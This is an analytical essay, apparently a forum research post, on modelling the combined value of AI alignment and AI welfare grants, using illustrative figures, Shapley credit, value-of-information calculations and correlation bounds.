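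The usefulness of suffering is therefore a shared parameter. Suppose suffering has an even chance of being useful. If it is, digital lives have a quality of 0.1 under human control and −0.3 after a takeover. If it isn't, the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. A unit of p is then worth 10 + 9 + 27 = 46 in the first case and 10 + 63 − 27 = 46 in the second, so the uncertainty makes no difference to the value of alignment. A simulation that drew the two qualities separately would still average 46, but a quarter of its runs would give −8. In those runs, suffering is useful to humans but useless to the AI, and a cautious funder would take them as a 25% chance that alignment does harm.

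A small chance of a bad takeover can matter a great deal to someone who gives extra weight to suffering. In a footnote to *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve perhaps 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable goods. Suppose nine takeovers in ten leave nothing and one in ten leaves digital lives worth −27. On average, T is −2.7 and a unit of p is worth 48.7. With a tenfold weight on suffering, T becomes −27 and a unit of p is worth 73, the same as if the bad takeover were certain and suffering had no extra weight. Dickens treats misaligned AI as neutral, which would leave out this effect even if he were right about nine cases in ten.

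Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. An AI that filled it with worthless structures could then be worse than an extinction that left no AI behind. Suppose aliens would have created 20 units of value with the same resources. Compared with extinction, a barren takeover is worth −20 and the human-controlled future is worth 46 − 20 = 26. Human control is still 46 units better than takeover. Counting aliens therefore lowers the value of preventing extinction but not the value of alignment, provided that humans and a rogue AI would displace the aliens equally.

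### Multiplying survival by quality

MacAskill's separation of Surviving from Flourishing is the best-known attempt to value both kinds of work at once. In the forum summary of the series, MacAskill defines failing to survive as anything that soon locks us into a future of nearly zero value. This includes both a pandemic that kills everyone and a valueless superintelligence that takes power without killing anyone. He is defining survival by the value of the future, whereas most published risk estimates define it by whether a particular event happens. The summary mentions a 4% chance of extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters, and Toby Ord's 16% for all existential risk this century. A modeler could end up using one minus any of these figures as p.

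Forethought sets the cutoff for survival near zero rather than at exactly zero because a takeover is very unlikely to have a value of exactly zero. With an exact cutoff, almost all present longtermist work, including alignment, would be work on Flourishing. Forethought says that we fail to survive if events this century essentially guarantee a future whose value is between -0.1% and 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future, which it takes to be one at the 99.99th percentile of one's estimates.

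Multiplying the factors prevents the worst mistakes with baselines, because advocates of one cause can't assume that the other's problem is already solved. It also counts the interaction exactly once.

But the cutoff is misleading if a takeover has much value, good or bad. If the best feasible future in the invented example is worth 100 units and a takeover leaves nothing, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 46%. If a takeover leaves 27 units, no outcome is close to zero, so Surviving is 100% and Flourishing is 42.2%. Multiplying Surviving by Flourishing gives the right total in both cases. But in the second case there seems to be no survival problem to solve, even though perfect alignment would add 0.2 × (46 − 27) = 3.8 units. A takeover worth −27 units also counts as survival, even though it is the worst outcome in the table.

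In its discussion of aliens, Forethought notes that a harmful takeover would count as survival, and it doesn't want to make the case for Flourishing by relabelling takeover prevention as Flourishing. It therefore measures value there from a baseline in which non-sentient AI takes over and pursues a worthless goal. This baseline deals with the aliens but not with a takeover whose digital minds have welfare of their own, so the model needs T as a separate term for such takeovers.

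The comparison between the two problems also depends on T. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates that if Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the problem of poor futures is 36 times as large as the problem of not surviving. Suppose the other 20% consists of takeovers worth 5% of the best feasible future. Preventing all of them would gain 1 percentage point instead of 2, which doubles the ratio to 72. If they are worth −10%, preventing them gains 4 points and the ratio falls to 18.

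Correlation is another problem, because Flourishing has to mean the quality of the future given that we survive. In Forethought's example of a well-run world and a badly run one, average Flourishing is 10%. But survivors are more likely to be in the well-run world, so Flourishing given survival is about 12%. Multiplying by the 80% chance of survival gives 9.6% of the best feasible future, rather than the 8% that comes from the plain averages. (For valuing extra survival, the right figure is still 1.9%.)

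Correlation matters more when a takeover has value, because the benefit of alignment is then the difference between two numbers that may be close. Suppose a careful world and a hasty world are equally likely. In the careful world p is 95% and w is 0.6, and in the hasty world p is 65% and w is 0.2. The averages are still 80% and 0.4. An alignment programme removes a tenth of the risk in each world, which raises p by an average of two percentage points.

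| What a takeover leaves behind | Value of the programme from averages | Value with the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 90 units at quality 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Most of the takeovers this programme prevents would have happened in the hasty world, where human control is worth 28 units and a takeover is worth 27. The correlation reduces the programme's value by about 30% if a takeover leaves nothing, and by about 70% if it leaves fairly good digital lives.

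### AI welfare work in futures that AI controls

AI welfare work may also affect the digital minds that exist after a takeover. If it raises their quality of life by Δw′, and a takeover leaves digital minds with a capacity for D′ units of welfare, its total value becomes

pDΔw + (1 − p)D′Δw′

The welfare programme in the first worked example raised w by 0.2 and was worth 14.40. If it helps equally many minds by the same amount after a takeover, it gains another 0.2 × 90 × 0.2 = 3.60, for a total of 18.00. The welfare team reached the same figure earlier by wrongly assuming that alignment was certain to succeed. Here the figure is correct, and there is no interaction term, because the programme helps just as much whether alignment succeeds or fails.

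An AI welfare team that claims the extra 3.60 assumes that a takeover leaves many sentient minds, while an alignment team that claims 0.92 assumes that it leaves nothing of value. These baselines are inconsistent. This would be an easy mistake to make, because alignment researchers are used to treating takeover as a total loss and advocates of AI welfare have good reason to worry about what comes after it.

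It's not clear how anybody could achieve this benefit. In the 2024 exchange under Saad's post, a commenter who had once hoped that research on sentience would help came to prefer nudging AI systems towards altruism and away from sadism during training, which would take fewer resources. Saad counted such measures as AI welfare work. Encouraging altruism might prevent the suffering that Shulman describes, but discouraging sadism wouldn't, since his rogue AI is merely indifferent. Forethought similarly proposes choosing goals for AI that would lead it to produce a good future even if we failed to align it and it took power. But a takeover would mean that training had failed to instil the goals its developers wanted, so they would need some reason to think that it had still instilled concern for other minds despite failing to instil obedience.

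Work to improve digital welfare after an AI takeover would, if it succeeded, make alignment less valuable. Suppose a takeover would otherwise leave 90 units of potential digital welfare at a quality of zero, and a welfare project raises that quality to 0.3. If the probability of alignment is 80%, the project is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 90 = 5.40. The alignment programme alone is worth 0.92. Together they are worth 5.78, less than the sum of their separate values, 6.32, because the alignment programme makes a takeover less likely and so reduces the chance that the welfare project will be needed.

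Some policies would make the two futures hard to tell apart. In a comment on MacAskill's forum summary, Ben West notes that giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm, but that humans would lose power almost at once because digital beings would greatly outnumber them. JackM replies that a world full of happy digital beings would still be flourishing. If p is the chance that humans stay in control, this policy lowers p while raising the quality of digital lives. A model with a single value for T would treat a peaceful, legal transfer of power the same as a takeover by Shulman's reward-seeking AI.

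## One model for both kinds of work

A joint model starts from a list of possible futures instead of a list of projects, so it can give a peaceful transfer of power and a hostile takeover different values. The modeller lists futures that can't overlap, gives each one a probability and a total welfare, then works out how each project would change those numbers. Nobody seems to have published such a model for alignment and AI welfare work, so the one below is only an illustration and uses the invented figures from the earlier examples.

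### A single list of futures

The list should separate futures that differ in anything that matters to both kinds of work. Here that means whether alignment succeeds, whether digital minds are sentient and whether lock-in happens. As before, human welfare is 10 units, and digital minds could have 90 if they are sentient. Their lives have an average quality of 0.1 under lock-in and 0.7 if people later correct their mistakes. Alignment has an 80% chance of success. Sentience and lock-in each have a 50% chance, and for now neither makes the other more likely.

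| Future | Chance | Total welfare | Chance × welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment succeeds, minds not sentient | 40% | 10 | 4.0 |
| Alignment succeeds, minds sentient, lock-in | 20% | 19 | 3.8 |
| Alignment succeeds, minds sentient, later correction | 20% | 73 | 14.6 |
| All futures | 100% | | 22.4 |

(Lock-in can also happen when the minds aren't sentient, but it then makes no difference to anyone's welfare, so those cases share a row.)

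A project can change this table only by moving probability between rows or changing the welfare in a row. The small alignment grant from the earlier examples raises the chance of success from 80% to 80.1%, which takes 0.1 percentage points from the top row and spreads them over the others. The total rises from 22.4 to 22.428. The small welfare grant raises the quality of locked-in lives by 0.002, which raises the welfare in the lock-in row from 19 to 19.18. With that grant alone, the total rises from 22.4 to 22.436. With both grants, the total is 22.464045. The last 0.000045 is the interaction term, which doesn't have to be added separately.

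Inconsistent baselines can't arise because there is only one table. If an alignment team assumed full quality for digital lives, it would have to write 100 in both rows with sentient minds, and everyone would see that the welfare grant had nothing left to improve.

The same model can value other projects. Work that lowers the chance of lock-in by 0.001 moves 0.0004 of probability from the lock-in row to the correction row, and so is worth 0.0216. If the welfare grant also makes AI slightly harder to control, lowering the chance that alignment succeeds by 0.0002, the grant's value falls from 0.036 to about 0.030. A modeller who thinks digital minds would exist after a takeover has to split the top row by sentience and give each part its own value.

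Real inputs would be ranges, so the modeller would fill in the whole table from one set of shared draws, calculate the total with and without each project, and repeat this many times. A project's value is the average difference between the two totals. If the simulation also draws which future happens, it needs to use the same random numbers with and without the project. In this example, about 1,900 paired runs reduce the sampling error for the alignment grant to the size of the grant's value. With fresh random numbers on each side, it would take about 1.7 million runs, because the random variation between futures would be much larger than the grant's effect.

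### What each grant is worth

The same figures give the value of each grant in each case. These values already include the chance that alignment succeeds, so the rows differ only in sentience and lock-in.

| Case | Chance | Alignment grant | Welfare grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sentient | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Sentient, lock-in | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.144 |
| Sentient, later correction | 0.25 | 0.073 | 0 |
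| Expected value | | 0.028 | 0.036 |

The welfare grant has the higher expected value, even though there is a three-in-four chance that it achieves nothing and the alignment grant would have been better. All of its value comes from the lock-in row. If the chance of lock-in were below about 42%, the alignment grant would have the higher expected value. The threshold was 37% when the minds were certain to be sentient. It is higher here because alignment work protects the humans whether or not the minds are sentient.

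### What the funder should learn first

Suppose the funder can make only one of these grants but can first get a definitive answer about sentience, lock-in, or both.

| What she learns | Expected value of her choice | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | |
| Whether the minds are sentient | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| Whether lock-in will happen | 0.05675 | 0.02075 |
| Both | 0.05925 | 0.02325 |

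As before, she makes the welfare grant unless she learns something that favours alignment. Switching gains her 0.010 if she learns that the minds aren't sentient and 0.0415 if she learns that people will correct their mistakes. Each discovery has a 50% chance, so the expected gains are 0.005 and 0.02075.

Knowledge about lock-in is worth four times as much because lock-in changes the value of the two grants in opposite directions. If the minds turn out not to be sentient, both grants lose value and the funder has only a poor alternative to switch to. If correction turns out to be coming, the welfare grant becomes useless and the alignment grant becomes more valuable. With the same $10 million budget, she should pay at most about $1.2 million to learn about sentience, $3.7 million to learn about lock-in, and $3.9 million to learn about both.

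The separate values add up to 0.02575, which is 0.0025 more than the value of learning both. This is double counting again, now between two research projects. If the minds aren't sentient and correction is coming, either answer alone would lead the funder to choose alignment, so the sum includes the same gain twice. Learning about sentience is worth only half as much to someone who already knows about lock-in.

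Learning about sentience becomes more valuable than learning about lock-in if the chance of lock-in is above about 88%, because there is little point in researching something nearly certain. The order also reverses if the chance of sentience is below about 12%, because the funder would then choose alignment by default, and learning that lock-in was coming would seldom change her mind. The same happens if welfare work improves digital lives by the same amount whether or not people later correct their mistakes. With an improvement of 0.001 in both cases, information about lock-in is worth only 0.00275. Changing the amount of human welfare never reverses the order by itself.

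A perfect forecast of lock-in is hard to imagine because lock-in depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, whereas sentience is at least a fact about a design that researchers can examine. But a lock-in forecast that was right 68% of the time would be worth as much to the funder as certainty about sentience. At 80% accuracy, it would be worth nearly eight times as much as an equally accurate sentience test. Below 58% it would be worth nothing, and political forecasts over such long periods may well be that bad.

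### Dividing the credit

The large programmes from the first worked example had a joint gain of 15.68, which is 0.36 more than the sum of their separate gains. The funder can report the joint gain without deciding how to divide the extra 0.36 between the programmes. She needs to divide it only if she wants to report a gain for each programme and have those gains add up to the joint gain.

| Rule | Alignment | AI welfare | Sum |
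|---|---|---|---|
| Each as if it were alone | 0.92 | 14.40 | 15.32 |
| Each as if it came last | 1.28 | 14.76 | 16.04 |
| Alignment comes first, then welfare | 0.92 | 14.76 | 15.68 |
| Welfare comes first, then alignment | 1.28 | 14.40 | 15.68 |
| Shapley value | 1.10 | 14.58 | 15.68 |

Marginal credit treats each programme as if it came last, so both get credit for the full 0.36. Crediting the programmes in the order they were funded gives the right total, but it makes a programme's credit depend on which was funded first. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a programme's credit over every possible order. With two programmes, it splits the interaction term equally.

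Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, explains that this is the only rule under which the credits add up to the total, equivalent participants get equal credit, the order of contributions doesn't matter, and anyone who never makes a difference gets nothing. In his example of what goes wrong when order does matter, Alice and Bob each have $1,000, and a project worth 15 units needs $2,000. If Alice waits until Bob has given his money, she can claim all 15 units.

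Marginal credit is too small when two people can replace each other. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz would each have invented without the other, so neither gets any marginal credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half. Marginal credit would also be too small for a programme for long reflection and a programme for AI welfare, because each does part of the other's work.

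Shapley values depend awkwardly on how participants are counted. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people and a charity whose reminders raise this to 35%. If the government is one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government is ten agencies, all of them necessary for the vaccinations, the charity's credit for the same work falls to about 45,000. The problem is milder for the alignment programme. If the AI welfare programme consists of two organisations that can achieve nothing without each other, three participants share the interaction term, and alignment's credit drops from 1.10 to 1.04.

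The calculation also requires the value of every combination of participants. Two programmes have four combinations, but twenty have about a million. Sempere says in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), which he wrote years before posting it, that Shapley values for existential risk work are "even more impossible" to measure than randomised trials, because one would have to create many different worlds. A joint model removes this difficulty because the modeller can switch projects on and off, but the resulting credits are only as accurate as the model.

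As a very rough substitute, he suggests that evaluators reduce each estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result needs. This works when every participant is indispensable. It would be far off here, because only the interaction term depends on both programmes and needs dividing. Halving the separate gains gives a total of 7.66, less than half the true total.

### Credit and choice

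Sempere goes further and recommends that people choose projects by their Shapley value. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later forum post, calls it the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Sempere's best argument is an example in which twenty people can either join a project that is worth 100 units and needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If they all maximize their marginal credit, they join the shared project because each can claim the full 100, and together they achieve 100 instead of 200.

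The example shows that marginal credit can mislead a group, but the group could compare 100 with 200 instead. A joint model makes that comparison directly, without dividing credit. Shapley values can also lead a funder to the wrong choice. Suppose the AI welfare programme is certain to go ahead, and the money for the alignment programme could do 1.20 units of good elsewhere. The alignment programme would add 1.28 units, so the funder should pay for it. But its Shapley value is 1.10, so a funder who went by Shapley values would spend the money elsewhere and do 0.08 units less good.

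One could reply that a programme certain to go ahead is no longer a participant. The Shapley value of the only remaining participant then equals its marginal gain, as Sempere himself notes, so the funder must again compare totals with and without her grant.

The interaction between ordinary grants is tiny, so how to divide credit matters only when a foundation reports what it has achieved over decades, or when people in each field tell donors what the whole field is worth.

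### Software that keeps the links

Most lists of cost-effectiveness estimates give each project a separate range in some common unit, such as life-years. *Relative Value Functions* (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, 2023) shows how much information this can lose. Suppose that giving an average person $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, and giving her $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500. Someone who sees only these two ranges will conclude that there is about a one in three chance that $1 is worth more than $5. But almost all the uncertainty is about how much a dollar helps her, which is the same in both cases.

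The same applies to two alignment grants. If one raises the chance of success by 0.001 and the other by 0.0012, the second is 20% better however many digital minds there are. If lives saved were estimated separately for each grant, with each range covering dozens of orders of magnitude, either grant would seem about equally likely to be the better one.

The institute proposes that modellers publish a function instead of a list. The user names two items, and the function returns the distribution of the ratio between their values. The modeller writes a line of code for each item, defining it in terms of other items where she can, and the software computes the ratios she hasn't estimated directly. People who disagree about how one field compares with another can still agree on the ratios within each field.

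The institute warns that a simple ratio fails when a project might do harm or might be worth nothing, as the welfare grant might. It also describes a version that returns the values of several items together, as a joint distribution. Comparing alignment with AI welfare requires a joint distribution, and the three-row table is a very small example of one.

The institute thinks different teams could write functions for their own fields and then join them approximately through shared items. This would suit two fields that seldom work together, but the teams would need to join the functions carefully. A single average ratio between the two grants, such as 1.29, would hide that the welfare grant is 7.6 times as good under lock-in and worthless otherwise.

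One possible extension, a function that takes whole sets of projects, would handle overlap. The institute points out that one can calculate Shapley values from such a function but can't recover the function from the Shapley values. For the large programmes, for example, someone who knows only that the credits are 1.10 and 14.58 can't tell whether the alignment programme would have achieved 0.92 or 1.10 by itself.

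All this depends on the software tracking when two estimates contain the same draw. Sempere gives an example in squiggle.c's *Folk Wisdom*, the notes to his small simulation library, where *a* is somewhere between 1 and 10, *b* is twice *a*, and *c* is *b* divided by *a*. If both uses of *a* refer to the same draw, *c* should be exactly 2. If the program draws *a* again, *c* can be far from 2, and in the notes it comes out at 19.7. (The notes give 0.5 for the version with one draw, but that is *a* divided by *b*.) He complains that users can't see whether *a* will be redrawn in Squiggle, the institute's language for estimates, or in squigglepy, a similar package from Rethink Priorities.

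In Squiggle, a modeller can store an uncertain quantity as a sample set, which is a fixed list of draws. The software combines these lists draw by draw, so the hundredth draw of one quantity goes with the hundredth draw of another. If sentience is a sample set, the alignment and welfare estimates use the same value for it in each run. Squigglepy can also create variables with a chosen correlation, according to a copy of its release notes on Safety CLI, so the tools for a joint model already exist. To check that she has used them properly, a modeller can divide a quantity by itself and see whether the result is exactly 1.

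### Guesses about correlations

A sceptic could object that a joint model needs more guesses than separate models do. Nobody knows the chance of sentience or of lock-in, and the modeller must also estimate how the two are related. Five uncertain quantities have ten pairwise correlations, and there are no data on any of those correlations.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, deals with the same complaint from engineers. It calls the idea that analysts may ignore correlations one of several "pernicious myths". Leaving out a correlation amounts to assuming independence, which is also a guess and often a bad one. When an analyst doesn't know how two events are related, the report recommends calculating the result for every possible relationship and giving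 the range. In one of its diagrams, two events have chances of 29% and 22%. The chance that both happen is 6.4% if they are independent, but could be anything from zero to 22% if their relationship is unknown.

The same method works for the two grants. Sentience and lock-in each have a 50% chance, so the chance of both is between 0% and 50%.

| Chance that minds are sentient and lock-in happens | Alignment grant | Welfare grant |
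|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 0.0415 | 0 |
| 25% (independent) | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 50% (always together) | 0.0145 | 0.072 |

The grants are equally good when this chance is about 21%, so the ranking depends on an assumption in the three-row table. But the funder doesn't need to know the exact correlation. If she thinks that sentience makes lock-in more likely, or has no effect on it, the welfare grant is better. If she thinks people would notice real suffering and keep their rules open to change, the chance could easily fall below 21%, and the alignment grant would be better. If she had made separate estimates, the ranking would still have depended on this question, but she wouldn't have seen it.

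One number is enough to describe how two yes-or-no questions are related. But Ferson and colleagues warn that a correlation coefficient usually gives little information about how two variables are related unless the analyst also knows the form of the relationship. This would be a serious problem for modeling the digital population. Its possible sizes differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so what matters is how digital minds fare in the few largest futures.

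It seems better to model causes than to guess ten correlations. Ferson and colleagues discuss engineering systems in which one fire or flood can disable several components at once, and note that such common causes often matter more than random failures. For digital minds, the date AGI arrives could be a common cause. A modeller could describe an early and a late arrival, and estimate the chance of alignment, the digital population and the chance of lock-in separately for each. These estimates would still be guesses, but experts could at least debate them.

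### False precision

A value such as 0.02075 suggests far more precision than anyone has about digital minds. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, also argue that the usual way of assessing charities at the margin relies on an empirical assumption that is false in many contexts. It may be false for the grants in this example. The model assumes that a little more money buys a little more safety, but most alignment grants might change nothing while a few produce all the benefit. An expected value can account for this if someone can estimate the chance that a grant is one of those few.

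The best protection is to vary the inputs and see which conclusions hold. If the chance of lock-in ranges from 10% to 80% and everything else stays the same, the better grant changes at 42%, so the model can't reliably rank the grants. But across that whole range, information about lock-in is worth more than information about sentience. A funder could reasonably act on that conclusion and ignore the ranking.

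### A separate budget for each field

A foundation could avoid most of this by giving each field its own budget. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* defends a policy of this kind. The organisation, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, says that moral frameworks disagree about what kind of thing matters at all, so it generally divides its resources by how credible each framework seems instead of using a single measure. It admits that the underlying philosophical position is controversial and that it won't do the most good by any single standard. An older Open Philanthropy update gives the more practical reason that judging every grant in the same terms would probably put all the money behind one worldview.

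This argument doesn't fit alignment and AI welfare very well. Someone with a single worldview who cares about the far future and counts digital minds has reason to fund both. The choice between them depends mostly on questions about sentience and lock-in, not on disagreements about what matters. The main exception is the value of creating happy beings, which affects the case for alignment far more than the case for AI welfare work.

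Separate budgets are easier to defend as a way to save work. In the simple model, every alignment grant protects the same future, so the value of that future cancels out when we compare alignment grants. An alignment team only needs to know how much it costs to reduce the risk by a given amount. NunoSempere sets thresholds of this kind. He estimates that funders should be eager to pay about $5.4 million to reduce existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. He gets this figure by supposing that the field spends all its money and brings the risk to zero, which doesn't require any view about digital minds.

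Somebody still has to make the difficult comparison when deciding how large each budget should be. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* expects this decision to need many deep judgment calls about values and facts. It suggests that staff might each estimate the key parameters, discuss their differences and record the medians. For alignment and AI welfare, those parameters would be the ones in the joint model.

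An equal split may be good enough if the staff can't agree. In the example, it does 0.032 units of good, 11% less than the welfare grant alone. If the chance of lock-in is really 20%, the welfare grant does 0.014 units of good and the split does 0.025. An equal split always does at least half as much good as the better option, as long as returns are proportional to spending and neither grant does harm.

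Diminishing returns strengthen the case for splitting. The original forum post *Worldview diversification* cites them as one reason not to put everything into one cause. Suppose each field's results grow with the square root of its spending, so four times the money does twice as much good. The best division then gives 38% to alignment and 62% to AI welfare, and an equal split does 99% as much good. A funder in this position would gain very little from a more accurate joint model.

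Separate budgets work badly for projects that affect both fields. Suppose the alignment budget can pay for one of two safety methods. The first raises the chance that alignment succeeds by 0.001, but it accustoms companies to harsh treatment of AI systems and lowers the quality of locked-in digital lives by 0.001. The second raises the chance by only 0.0008 and has no side effects. A team that looks only at risk will pick the first method, even though it is worth 0.010 after the harm to digital minds and the second is worth 0.022. The foundation could prevent this and keep its separate budgets by making each team estimate its side effects on the other field from one shared table of futures.
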